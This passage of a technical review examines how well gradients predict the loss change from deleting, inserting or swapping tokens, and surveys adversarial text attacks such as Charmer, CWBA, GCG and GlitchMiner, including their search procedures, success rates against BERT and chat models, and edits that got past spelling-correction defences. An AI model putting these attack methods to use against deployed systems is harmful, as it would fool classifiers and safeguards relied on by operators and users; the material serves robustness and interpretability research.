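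They compare the problem to a firing squad of two soldiers. Stopping either one doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them separately makes neither seem responsible. Their remedy changes only the backward pass, recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature to spread the weight more evenly. The resulting gradient approximates the effect of weakening several tokens at once. They add that this gradient is right only if the edit really affects all of those tokens. If the edit deletes only one word, the small effect measured for that word alone is correct.

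The same redundancy makes deletion a doubtful measure of importance, so many researchers don't treat it as conclusive. But an attacker or tester who wants to know how deleting a word changes the loss can find out exactly by running the model without that word.

### Deleting, zeroing and masking

Researchers use "removing a word" to mean several different operations. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured importance by erasing words, or parts of their internal representation, and observing the effect on the model. Later work often keeps this definition but calculates importance differently. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) defines a token as important if removing it makes the loss much worse, but ranks tokens by multiplying each one's embedding and gradient entry by entry and taking the length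 of the resulting vector. Because a length has no sign, this ranking can't distinguish tokens that help the model from tokens that harm it. *Photon* (2026), which speeds up a model for three-dimensional images by discarding visual tokens, treats removal as setting a token's internal vector to zero and estimates the effect with the dot product of that vector and its gradient.

Setting a token's vector to zero doesn't remove the token, which still takes a share of the attention weight, as in Gong's example. In the toy model, this explains the difference between the last two columns of the deletion table. The leftover 0 lowers the loss by a further 0.155, exactly the effect of inserting a 0 into (0, 1). People who shorten inputs to make models faster ran into the same problem. *DynamicViT* (2021), on an image model that drops uninformative patches, reports that zeroed patches still influenced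 the rest through the softmax, and *Infor-Coef* (2023) makes the same point for text. Both methods instead mask the dropped tokens inside the softmax, as a gate of 0 does.

Zeroing a token's embedding remains popular partly because the embedding can also be multiplied by a fraction. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026), which trains one network to highlight the words that another relies on, explains that multiplying a token's label by 0.25 makes no sense. Scaling the embedding from 1 through 0.25 to 0 gives a smooth path, but the path ends at a sentence of the same length with a zero vector in it. A gate on attention ends closer to a real deletion, though the tokens after the gated one keep their old position numbers.

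Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) on SNLI and single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Every method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy came from how the method removed them.

In the test by Hase and colleagues, hiding words from attention or replacing them with the mask token reduced accuracy the least. On SST-2, deleting the words left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points less accurate than hiding them did, and zero vectors left BERT up to 10.45 points less accurate than mask tokens did. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) had proposed filling each gap with plausible words and averaging the predictions, because sentences containing zeros are unlike anything in the training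 data. In the test, this method was often more than 10 points worse than the best one.

These figures show which kind of damage to a sentence reduces a model's accuracy least, but that may not be the kind a tester needs to study. Someone who plans to delete words should measure the effect of deleting them, even if hiding them disturbs the model less. Accuracy also can't show whether a method gives the right loss for any single word.

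The differences largely disappeared when Hase and colleagues added shortened versions of the texts to the training data. Accuracy on the damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on intact ones fell by 0.7 points on average. The only clear difference left was a 2.23-point gap between hiding and zeroing when 80% of the words were removed.

More recent models may be less sensitive to the choice. *SyntaxShap* (2024) hid unimportant words from attention or replaced them with random ones, and found little difference for Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023. For the older GPT-2, random words gave slightly less faithful explanations. But *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on how a method removes tokens, and notes that many programs keep the length stable by replacing tokens instead of deleting them.

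### Learning which words to mask

A gate can also guide a search that takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, instead of relying on one long extrapolation. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduces DiffMask, which trains a small network to set gates that hide as many words as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same.

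Each gate z mixes a word's embedding x with a learned baseline vector b:

mixed embedding = z × x + (1 − z) × b

They learn the baseline b because multiplying by zero would assume that the zero vector carries no information. This kind of gate keeps the token in the sentence. Closing it replaces the word with b, and the derivative at z = 1 is the substitution formula, (x − b) · dL/dx. The deletion score for the blank in VL-Attack is the same expression with the blank as the baseline.

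A nearly closed gate still lets information through, and later layers can amplify it. Each gate therefore has to end at exactly 0 or leave the word visible, but a rule that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative. DiffMask draws each gate at random from a distribution that has a nonzero probability of giving exactly 0 but otherwise varies smoothly, so training can follow gradients even though some words vanish completely in every run.

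To test this, De Cao and colleagues searched exhaustively for the smallest sufficient set of words in film-review sentences and compared it with the words selected using the gates. For this comparison they fitted the gates to each sentence separately, without the small network. The gates found an optimal set for 32.67% of the sentences, against 8.83% for REINFORCE, which learns from random trials without a gradient through the gates. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues later used similar gates to find which neurons control grammatical agreement, in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021). Their search took half an hour, against 3.6 hours for REINFORCE at the same setting.

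So smooth gates can lead to good discrete choices, although they didn't lead to an optimal set for two thirds of the sentences. De Cao and colleagues don't regard the smallest set as the best explanation anyway. They trained a model to predict whether a list has more 8s than 1s. Exhaustive search reduced each list to a single digit, because that was enough to keep the answer, but the model had to count all the 8s and 1s to be right almost every time. A model may therefore use a word even if deleting it doesn't change the output.

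### Comparing the gradient with real deletions

Leave-one-out runs the model once for each word, with that word deleted, so it gives the exact effect of each deletion, which the gradient only estimates. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used embedding times gradient to find the least important word in a text, removed it, and repeated the process. They write that this estimate selects the same words for removal as leave-one-out, but they give no figures. If so, the estimate was good enough to choose the next word in their models, which predate today's transformers, but the sizes of the changes it predicted may still have been wrong.

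Their experiments also show why a gradient from the full question describes only the first deletion. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed a single unimportant word. In another example, they cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

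In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared three ways of ranking words in LSTM models: the gradient, leave-one-out and the attention weights. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The gradient's agreement with leave-one-out was higher than attention's by more than 0.2 on average. Attention's agreement was low, between 0.05 and 0.44 depending on the data, so the gradient's was probably only moderate.

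Their gradient also held the attention weights fixed, which leaves out half of the toy model's derivative. For the 2 in (0, 1, 2), this variant predicts that removal lowers the loss by 1.330, which is closer to the true 0.844 than the full gradient's 1.896. For the 1, it predicts that removal lowers the loss by 0.245 instead of 0.104, but removal actually raises the loss by 0.186.

Edin and colleagues tested gradient methods on seven language models from 2024, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and six sets of texts. They scored each method by how far the model's confidence fell when they removed the words the method rated highest. Their modified gradient beat embedding times gradient in 41 of the 42 combinations of model and text set. With Gemma-2 9B answering yes-or-no questions, the modified gradient scored 0.43 and embedding times gradient scored 0.00.

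The modified gradient uses the higher softmax temperature, holds layer normalization fixed, and halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. The halving corrects the double counting in the 180 example. When Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, for Gemma-2 2B on the same questions, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without the fixed normalization and 0.09 without the halving. Double counting seems to distort the plain estimate more than self-repair does.

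Hase and colleagues came closest to testing a gate directly. They made the attention mask differentiable, took the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's gate, and used it to decide which hidden word to restore and which visible word to hide. They modelled this method, which they call Taylor search, on HotFlip. They compared it with a random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best, and allowed both methods the same number of passes, usually 1,000. Random search did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons in their main results. On SNLI, for example, hiding the words chosen by random search lowered the model's confidence by 87.4 points, compared with 73.2 for Taylor search.

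The formula for one layer suggests a reason. The gradient for restoring a word, taken at gate 0, is too large by a factor of 1 + r, and the gradient for hiding one, taken at gate 1, is too small by the same factor. A search that compares the two therefore overrates restoring heavily weighted words and underrates hiding them. The search procedure may also be a cause, since Taylor search changes one pair of words at a time and can get stuck, while random search can't. Hase and colleagues don't compare the predicted changes with the real ones, a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

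### A neutral token as the reference

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* applies the substitution formula to a reward model. It avoids changing the text's length by using as its reference the embedding of a "null" token that takes the real token's place. It then uses the tokens' estimated influences to divide the grade for a reasoning step among them, as a training signal for another model.

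The method uses the reward model's padding token as the null token, because it almost never occurs inside an answer but is still a real token. In a comparison on mathematics problems, the experimenters trained the same model with four different null tokens:

| Null token | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | 51.4% |
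| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |

The end-of-turn token did slightly worse than giving every token in a step the same reward, which produced 50.6%. The paper attributes this to the token marking the end of an answer, which is relevant to what the reward model grades, so inserting it adds information. The paper also suggests that the average and the zero vector do worse than padding because the reward model never receives them as inputs, which may make the first-order estimate less reliable.

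The training ignores the sign of each influence and uses only its size. A version that rewarded tokens with a positive influence and penalized those with a negative one solved 52.6% of the problems, compared with 53.8% without signs. The paper suggests that an imbalance between the positive and negative terms may be the cause. Wrong signs could have the same effect, and they arise easily in the toy model when the reference is far from the word. The paper reports no comparison between the estimates and exact replacement, which would take 500 extra runs of the reward model for a 500-token answer.

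## Trying the edits and measuring the loss without a gradient

A model can process a text before and after an insertion or deletion even though the lengths differ, so the exact change in loss is always well defined. Some researchers therefore measure the loss after these edits instead of estimating it with a gradient. The number of runs can become too large, so the search needs another way to choose which edits to test.

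Abad Rocamora and colleagues take this approach in Charmer, an attack that inserts, deletes and replaces single characters. It needs only the model's output scores, so it works without access to the parameters.

### An empty symbol between all the characters

Charmer writes an empty symbol before, between and after the characters of a text. "Hello" becomes a row of 11 slots, five with letters and six with the empty symbol, and a text of |S| characters becomes a row of 2|S| + 1 slots. Every edit is then a replacement in this row. Putting a character in an empty slot inserts it, and putting the empty symbol in a letter's slot deletes the letter. Charmer then removes the remaining empty symbols and gives the text to the model.

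Trying every choice of slot and symbol produces every text at edit distance 1. With a 26-letter alphabet, "hello" has 11 × 27 = 297 choices, which give 280 different new strings. The other 17 choices either duplicate one of these strings (deleting either "l" gives "helo") or leave the word unchanged.

Charmer's empty symbol resembles HotFlip's padded row, but it is only used to number the possible edits and doesn't supply a gradient. HotFlip's classifier takes the padding as input, so the padding has an embedding and the loss has a derivative with respect to it. Charmer's program removes the empty symbol before any model receives the text.

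The tokenizer also blocks the gradient, because its rules have no derivative. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write the model as f(G(S) T), where G turns the text S into one-hot vectors, T is the embedding table and f is the rest of the network. The backward pass goes through f and T and stops at G.

### What one character does to the tokens

A character substitution keeps the number of characters the same but often changes the number of tokens. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give the example of "boston", which is one token, and "bosfon", which splits into "bo", "sf" and "on". In tokens, this one-letter substitution is a replacement and two insertions, so the substitution formula can't score it. Whether a misspelling changes the number of tokens also depends on the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*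 (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, one tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole and splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro", so the count rises from one to two. Another splits "doctor" into "do" and "ctor" and "doctro" into "doc" and "tro", so the count stays at two.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect for five families of tokenizer. One random character substitution changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, counted by edit distance, whereas deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. A model that reads single characters avoids the problem. With a tenth of the characters corrupted, it kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, compared with 49% to 55% for three models that read larger tokens. When the test deleted words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%.

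Changing more tokens doesn't always do more damage, however. Tao and colleagues found that, at the same token edit distance, word edits moved a model's representation of a sentence about three times as far as character edits did. Their edits were random, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve.

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the gradient by working on the tokens directly. Their attack, CWBA, uses the gradient to find the most influential words and splits each into at least three pieces. It then replaces the middle pieces by gradient descent on a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with penalties for pieces that differ from the originals in appearance or length. But the model's tokenizer splits the resulting text again and may not produce the pieces that the attack chose. For example, "bo", "sl" and "on" become "bos" and "lon". The pieces changed in 31.2% of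 the attacked words, although this made only 3% of the attacks fail.

### The search and its cost

Charmer scores a text by the highest score of any wrong answer minus the score of the right one, so a positive number means that the model has made a mistake. The search repeats the following steps:

1. Put a test character, a blank space, in each of the 2|S| + 1 slots in turn, and run the model on each result. If the slot already holds a space, delete it instead.
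2. Keep the 20 slots with the highest loss.
3. Try every character of the alphabet, and the empty symbol, in each of those slots, and run the model on all the resulting texts.
4. Make the edit with the highest loss, and stop if the model now gives a wrong answer.

On SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, a sentence has 214 slots on average and the alphabet has 55 characters. Testing every edit would take about 214 × 56 = 11,984 runs. Charmer needs 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 for each edit it makes, or about 2,000 for an average successful attack. The reduction is larger for long texts. For the longest article in the AG's News test set, which has 844 characters, testing every edit would take about 140,000 runs, while Charmer needs 3,349. Charmer still needs far more runs than a gradient does, but they are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once.

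The test character acts as a placeholder. For an empty slot, the first step measures how inserting the placeholder changes the loss, but not how replacing it changes the loss further. The third step measures the combined change, but only for the slots that were kept.

The toy model shows how this can go wrong. The sentence (0, 1) has five slots. With 0 as the test word, each of the three empty slots scores −0.155 and the slot of the 1 scores −0.731. The slot of the 0 already holds the test word, so the program deletes it, which raises the loss by 0.269. An attacker who keeps only this highest-scoring slot will replace the 0 with 2 and raise the loss by 1.000. The best edit is to replace the 1 with 2, which raises the loss by 1.031, but the attacker misses it because that slot has the lowest score.

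Measuring the loss exactly also doesn't prevent mistakes that come from choosing edits one at a time. With two edits to lower the loss of (0, 1), a greedy search makes the best single edit first, replacing the 1 with −1. Its best next edit replaces the 0 with −2, and the two edits together lower the loss by 2.000. Replacing both words with −2 would lower it by 2.731, but the search doesn't find this pair because −2 is slightly worse than −1 as a first step.

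The shortlist worked well. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed one edit per sentence on SST-2 and varied the number of slots from 1 to 70. The success rate rose with the number of slots, but only slightly beyond 20, and their choice of slots did much better than a random one. Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 chat model, takes much longer to run, so they first hid each token in turn to find the ten most influential, then searched only 40 slots inside those tokens. Keeping one slot per edit reduced the average attack time on SST-2 from 3.32 to 1.47 seconds, while the success rate hardly changed (95.60% against 95.47%).

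### Results on BERT

The 2024 results below are for BERT, so they don't show how current models would do. TextGrad is a gradient-based attack that replaces tokens. Distance is the average edit distance in characters.

| Attack | SST-2 success | Distance | Seconds | AG's News success | Distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |
| CWBA | 72.92% | 8.55 | 33.81 | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.15 |
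| TextGrad | 94.04% | 21.61 | 19.94 | 85.85% | 55.38 | 7.98 |

Charmer fooled BERT more often than either gradient-based attack and changed far fewer characters. It was also faster than both on SST-2, even though it ran the model thousands of times.

The comparison with TextGrad is uneven because character distance makes any word attack look large. Replacing "film" with "movie" is one word edit but five character edits. Charmer leaves typing errors and stray punctuation, whereas a word attack leaves real words that may change the meaning. The two kinds of attack also seem to exploit different weaknesses, since training BERT on Charmer's texts made it no harder to fool with word substitutions.

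There is also no neutral way to compare how much different edits damage the text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, is 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The misspelled sentence keeps the meaning of the first but has by far the highest perplexity, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues advise against using perplexity to judge whether an attack is noticeable.

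CWBA is more closely comparable to Charmer, because it is also designed to make small changes in spelling. But it rewrites whole pieces of words, starting with at least two words per text, so it can't make the single-character edits that were often enough for Charmer. Liu and colleagues had also reported a higher success rate for CWBA on their own BERT model, whose accuracy on AG's News fell from 95.1% to 3.2%. Their count of about six queries per text can't include the optimization, which runs for 300 steps.

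Charmer's most common edits were insertions of punctuation marks, such as brackets, full stops and question marks. HotFlip, using its shift estimate, chose insertions only about 7% of the time. The two attacks' models and rules differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the estimate, but an attack that only substituted characters could not have made Charmer's insertions.

Length-changing edits also got past defences that correct spelling before the model reads a text. One such defence, a robust encoding of words, held Charmer's success rate on SST-2 to 0.96% when the attack had to follow five rules, including not changing the first and last letters of words and using only lowercase letters. The rate rose to 98.09% without the lowercase rule, which also excluded spaces and punctuation. A separate typing-error corrector changed "ch rming", which is "charming" split by a space, to "cold running".

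### A gradient version of the same attack

The fairest test of the gradient is in an appendix to the Charmer paper, where Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare Charmer with a version that uses projected gradient ascent. Both versions choose slots with the test character. Charmer then runs the model on every candidate text, whereas the gradient version mixes the candidates into a single input:

mixed input = u₁ × E₁ + u₂ × E₂ + … , with every u at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

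Each E is the list of token embeddings of one candidate text, padded with zeros at the end so that all the lists have the same length. The program takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights u and moves them in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects them to the nearest set of weights that satisfies the two conditions. It repeats these steps, then picks the candidate with the largest weight.

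This gives a continuous path between texts of different lengths, so the gradient exists. The path relies on padding. The paper notes that adding zeros doesn't change the model's output for a single text, which is true if the model ignores the padded positions. In a mixture, though, those positions hold a fraction of the longer candidates' tokens, and the model has to process them. In the toy model, this path gives the same poor estimate for inserting a 2 as the placeholder 0 did.

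An early edit that changes the number of tokens shifts all the later ones, so the mixture averages unrelated tokens, much as HotFlip's sum compared unrelated letters. The mixture itself corresponds to no text. The highest loss a mixture can reach is at least as high as the best candidate's, because a mixture can put all its weight on one candidate. But the candidate with the largest weight in the best mixture may not be the best candidate, and the paper says only that it will "hopefully" fool the model.

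The table also includes the faster version of Charmer, which keeps one slot instead of 20 but still measures every loss exactly. MNLI, QNLI and RTE are datasets of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or answers a question.

| Data | Gradient version | Seconds | Exact, one slot | Seconds | Exact, 20 slots | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 86.94% | 8.15 | 95.86% | 3.12 | 98.51% | 8.74 |
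| MNLI | 99.05% | 0.85 | 100% | 0.21 | 100% | 1.45 |
| QNLI | 81.19% | 5.15 | 94.69% | 1.33 | 97.68% | 9.19 |
| RTE | 72.64% | 0.65 | 89.55% | 0.29 | 97.01% | 2.50 |
| SST-2 | 97.52% | 1.09 | 100% | 0.34 | 100% | 1.27 |

The gradient version was faster than the full search but fooled BERT less often on every collection. It also needed more edits on every collection except RTE, where the distances were almost equal. The one-slot search was both faster and more successful than the gradient version on every collection, so testing fewer slots was a better way to save time than using the gradient. These results are evidence against only one relaxation on a small model, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues still think that combining the gradient's efficiency with exact testing is promising.

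### Gradients for swaps, predictions for insertions

Other researchers use the gradient where it exists and find insertions by other means. They usually start from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack on chat models. It shortlists token swaps with the first-order estimate, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. GCG can't change the number of tokens.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) uses such swaps in Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which searches for readable text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. EPO keeps several texts, each with a different balance between readability and activation. The paper reports that a search using single swaps gets stuck when two neighbouring tokens belong together, because changing either one alone makes the text worse.

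A later extension of EPO adds insertions, deletions and "logit-swaps", which are replacements. The inserted and replacement tokens both come from the model's own predictions. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes this extension and introduces a related search, which starts from single tokens and lengthens them by adding likely next tokens at the end or in the middle. The middle insertions are necessary because the search measures the feature's activation at the last token. If a feature responds only to "foo", a search that can only add to the end will produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the words before it.

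Once the texts are long enough, ADAPT chooses between gradient-guided swaps and logit-swaps with equal probability. Until then, it uses insertions in place of logit-swaps. It runs the model on every candidate, however it was generated, partly because Cardoso and colleagues found the gradient's ranking of swaps unreliable.

The model's predictions can replace the gradient for shortlisting candidates because they take little computation. One forward pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary after each position, and so gives candidate insertions for nearly every gap, just as one backward pass scores every substitution. But these probabilities measure how well a token fits the words before the gap, not how much it would change the loss, so a damaging but unlikely word may never become a candidate. BEAST, an attack that uses no gradients, saves even more computation because the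 run that scores a candidate also supplies the predictions for lengthening it.

*ContextBench* (2025) combines EPO's swaps with a second model, LLaDA, which generates text by filling in masked positions in any order. The method freezes the tokens that activate the feature most and uses LLaDA to rewrite the others. LLaDA uses the words on both sides of a position, unlike a model that writes from left to right.

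### Learning to score insertions

Text-diffusion models learn to rebuild texts that a program has damaged step by step. LLaDA, one such model, is trained on texts with masked tokens, which keeps the length fixed. Some newer models are trained on texts with deleted tokens instead and learn to put them back. This training gives a score for every possible insertion without differentiating with respect to the text.

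*Beyond Masks* trains a network to output a table with one row per position and one column per word in the vocabulary. A backward pass gives a table of substitution scores with the same shape, but here each entry scores inserting that word after that position. To compute the training target, the program counts the ways to get the shortened text by deleting tokens from the original. It then makes the same count for the shortened text with the new word inserted, and divides the second count by the first.

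For example, take single letters as tokens, with "babgbag" as the original and "bag" as the shortened text. There are five ways to find "bag" in the original and three ways to find "babg", so the target for inserting a "b" between the "a" and the "g" is 3/5 = 0.6. This is also the average number of b's missing from that gap, since one of the five ways skips one "b" there, another skips two, and the other three skip none.

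Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion*, train a model to predict the expected number of tokens still missing from each gap. The model inserts mask tokens at a rate that depends on this number and fills them in later. The masks are placeholders, like those in the attacks that differentiate at an intermediate sentence, but a separately learned quantity determines where they go. Converting an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA to this method took three days of training on 16 processors, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 58% to 67%.

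*A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026) treats texts of every length up to a maximum as states of one random process, in which deleting a token is a jump from one state to another. If the process always deletes the last token, learning to reverse it gives the ordinary left-to-right language model.

All these models score how likely an insertion is given their training texts, not how it would change another model's loss. An attacker could use them to propose insertions but would still have to test each one. A network that predicted the change in loss would need measured loss changes as training data. *White-to-Black* trains a similar network, but on HotFlip's gradient-based choices.

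## How well the gradient predicts even a substitution

The objections to scoring insertions and deletions with a gradient assume that the gradient works for substitutions. If it predicts substitutions badly too, a length-changing edit is only a harder case of the same problem, and an attacker who accepts the errors for substitutions has less reason to avoid insertions and deletions. The error for a substitution would still shrink to zero as the new word gets closer to the old one, while the effect of inserting a placeholder doesn't depend on which word then replaces it. But no vocabulary contains words arbitrarily close to one another, so this difference matters less if substitution errors are large in real models.

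### Distance and curvature

Taylor's theorem gives the part of the loss change that the first-order estimate leaves out. If d is the step from the old embedding to the new one, then

exact loss change = d · dL/de + ½ × dᵀHd

where H, called the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient itself changes. The formula holds exactly for H at some point on the straight line between the two embeddings, but the theorem doesn't identify the point.

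Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, use first-order estimates to decide which tokens of a model's written reasoning to cut. They derive a limit on the error for a model's internal vectors, and the same limit applies to embeddings:

size of the error ≤ ½ × β × ‖d‖²

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the step and β is the largest curvature on the line. Doubling the step in the same direction doubles the estimate but quadruples the limit on its error.

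Ranking by dot product therefore favours distant words, whose estimates are least reliable. The estimate is the length of the step, times the length of the gradient, times the cosine of the angle between them, so a distant word can score well even if the step to it is poorly aligned with the gradient. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and β is 0.5. A word at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.8, and a word at distance 4 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.2 and ranks first. But the true change for the nearer word must be between 0.55 and 1.05, while for the distant one it could be anywhere from −2.8 to 5.2.

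The ranking doesn't account for how far a token is from the current word, because subtracting the current word's score doesn't change the order at a position. Picking the highest of 40,000 noisy scores also tends to select words whose errors happen to raise their scores.

### Improvements at every gradient rank

Cardoso and colleagues tested the ranking on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024. They searched for prompts that strongly activate its latents. A latent is a direction in the model's internal vectors that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognizable feature of the text, such as a mention of magnets. They searched with GCG, the gradient-guided token-swapping attack, using the negative of the latent's activation as the loss.

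They chose 50 latents of varying difficulty and took the saved prompts from GCG's most and least successful runs on each. For these prompts, they generated 64 candidate swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and another 64 from the model's own predictions of likely tokens. They ran the model on all of them and recorded the gradient rank of every swap that raised the activation.

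Cardoso and colleagues found that improvements were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranked candidates, so a token near the top of the shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. However, the top ranks supplied a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient did find some very good swaps among many mediocre ones.

The swaps taken from the model's predictions included improvements that the shortlist missed. Many came from the middle of the gradient's ranking, and more came from the very bottom, where the tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient systematically undervalued these tokens, which may matter for attacks too, since Charmer's most common edits were insertions of punctuation marks.

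The even spread doesn't mean the gradient is useless, because every token on the shortlist had already passed a strict test. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary instead, improvements were more common at the better ranks. The gradient evidently separates promising tokens from unpromising ones but orders the promising ones poorly. The experiment didn't directly compare the predicted and exact change for each swap, so it doesn't show how large the errors were.

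They also compared complete search methods on 486 latents from six layers. GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST, which uses no gradients, on 56.4% of the latents. GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST in the last ones, and the two often failed on different latents. ADAPT, which mixes both kinds of swap, beat GCG on 70.4% of the latents and BEAST on 84.0%.

ADAPT also starts from better prompts and keeps a more varied set of them, so this result doesn't show that the mixture of swaps made the difference. The starting point matters, since GCG did better from a prompt the model had written than from random tokens in 62% of cases. Even runs from the same prompt differed, with a median gap of a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. EPO, which could insert and delete tokens as well as swap them, did worse than GCG on 63.2% of the latents. Cardoso and colleagues attribute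 this to how EPO selects prompts, so it isn't evidence against length-changing edits.

### Staying near the current token

If the error grows with distance, a search can limit it by taking short steps. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches this way for glitch tokens, which make a language model behave erratically, often because they were rare in its training data. A common test is to ask the model to repeat a token, since it often outputs something else when the token is a glitch token.

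Their search looks for tokens that make the model uncertain about what to write next, as measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. At each step, the search uses the gradient at the current token to estimate the entropy for the 32 nearest untested tokens. It then computes the exact entropy for the eight with the highest estimates and moves to the best one. Each estimate covers only a short distance, but the search can travel far across the vocabulary because each step starts from the new token.

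Wu and colleagues tested ten chat models and counted the real glitch tokens among the first 1,000 and 2,000 tokens that each method proposed. Magikarp is an earlier method that looks for unusual embeddings.

| Tokens proposed | GlitchMiner, average | Magikarp, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 612.0 | 553.9 |
| 2,000 | 980.1 | 885.6 |

Magikarp did better in a few cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found 664 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 proposals, against 568 for GlitchMiner, though GlitchMiner was ahead after 2,000.

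Magikarp doesn't use gradients, so these averages don't test whether the estimate is more accurate for short steps. GlitchMiner's ablations come closer to testing this. It found far fewer glitch tokens when it could move to any token in the vocabulary, and larger neighbourhoods generally gave worse results. Wu and colleagues conclude that the Taylor estimate becomes less accurate further from the current token.

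Another possible explanation is the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster in the embedding space, which a rival method, GlitchHunter, relies on. A search that stays near the last glitch token would then find more of them even if its estimates were no better than guesses. Comparing the estimated and exact entropies at different distances would show which explanation is right, and the program already computes both for eight tokens at every step.

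Staying close also has a price for an attacker, as the weaker results of Michel and colleagues' near-neighbour attack showed.

### Correcting for curvature

Another remedy is to estimate the missing curvature term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies this for activation patching, which replaces one part of a model's internal state with its value from a different input and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching approximates that change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two values. A word substitution has the same form, with the embedding as the part that changes.

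The error is the sum of ½ dᵀHd and a remainder that grows with the cube of the distance, where d is the change in the embedding and H is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point. To compute the first term without building all of H, a program takes the dot product of the gradient and d and differentiates the result, which gives Hd with one extra backward pass. Dividing the size of this correction by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score. If the score is well below 1, the estimate is probably sound. If it is near or above 1, the curvature could change even the estimate's sign.

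In the toy model, with input (0, 1), the score is below 0.5 for every replacement of the 1 and above 2 for every replacement of the 0. The first-order estimate got the sign wrong for two replacements of the 0. Adding the correction fixes both signs but overshoots when −2 replaces 0, predicting a rise of 0.460 when the true rise is 0.127.

Zhang and Wang reduce this overshoot by dividing the path into several short steps and correcting each one. The upper bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps, and on Llama 3.1 8B, five steps cut the error by up to 82%. They also tested a shortcut that uses only the curvature at the replaced part, but it made the estimates worse than no correction, with errors above 750%. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04), so most of the error arises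 in later layers.

For a single word, this correction has little practical use, because it takes one forward and two backward passes, while running the model on the new sentence takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. The correction also depends on d, so it differs for every candidate word. An attacker could compute the full table H for one position with 512 extra backward passes, then correct the estimates for all 40,000 words by matrix multiplication. That takes far less computation than 39,999 exact runs, but covering every position in a 20-word sentence would take 10,240 extra passes, while the uncorrected estimates need none.

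The same limitation applies to a correction that avoids second derivatives, which comes from work on training networks that make discrete choices. When a network picks one item from a list partway through its computation, the choice has no derivative. The common workaround, the straight-through estimator, treats the choice as a smooth function during the backward pass. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves that, on average, this amounts to replacing the exact difference between two choices with the first-order estimate that attackers use for substitutions.

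Their method, ReinMax, averages the gradients at the two ends:

estimated change = ½ × (gradient at the old choice + gradient at the new choice) · d

Averaging the gradients at the old and new words is accurate to second order. In the toy model, it predicts a change of −1.255 for replacing 1 with −2. The gradient at the old word alone predicts −2.783, and the true change is −0.969. But the average requires a gradient at the new word, and the forward pass for that gradient already gives the exact loss. ReinMax avoids the extra runs because training samples many choices. Each run computes the gradient at one sampled item, and over many runs every item serves as both the old choice and the new one.

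The better estimate helped in training. For a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into discrete codes, the average training loss was 103.21 with ReinMax and 116.72 with the straight-through estimator. The next-best method closed much of that gap without a second-order estimate, reaching 104.25. On a test of parsing nested lists, accuracy was 68.07% with ReinMax and 66.26% with the straight-through estimator.

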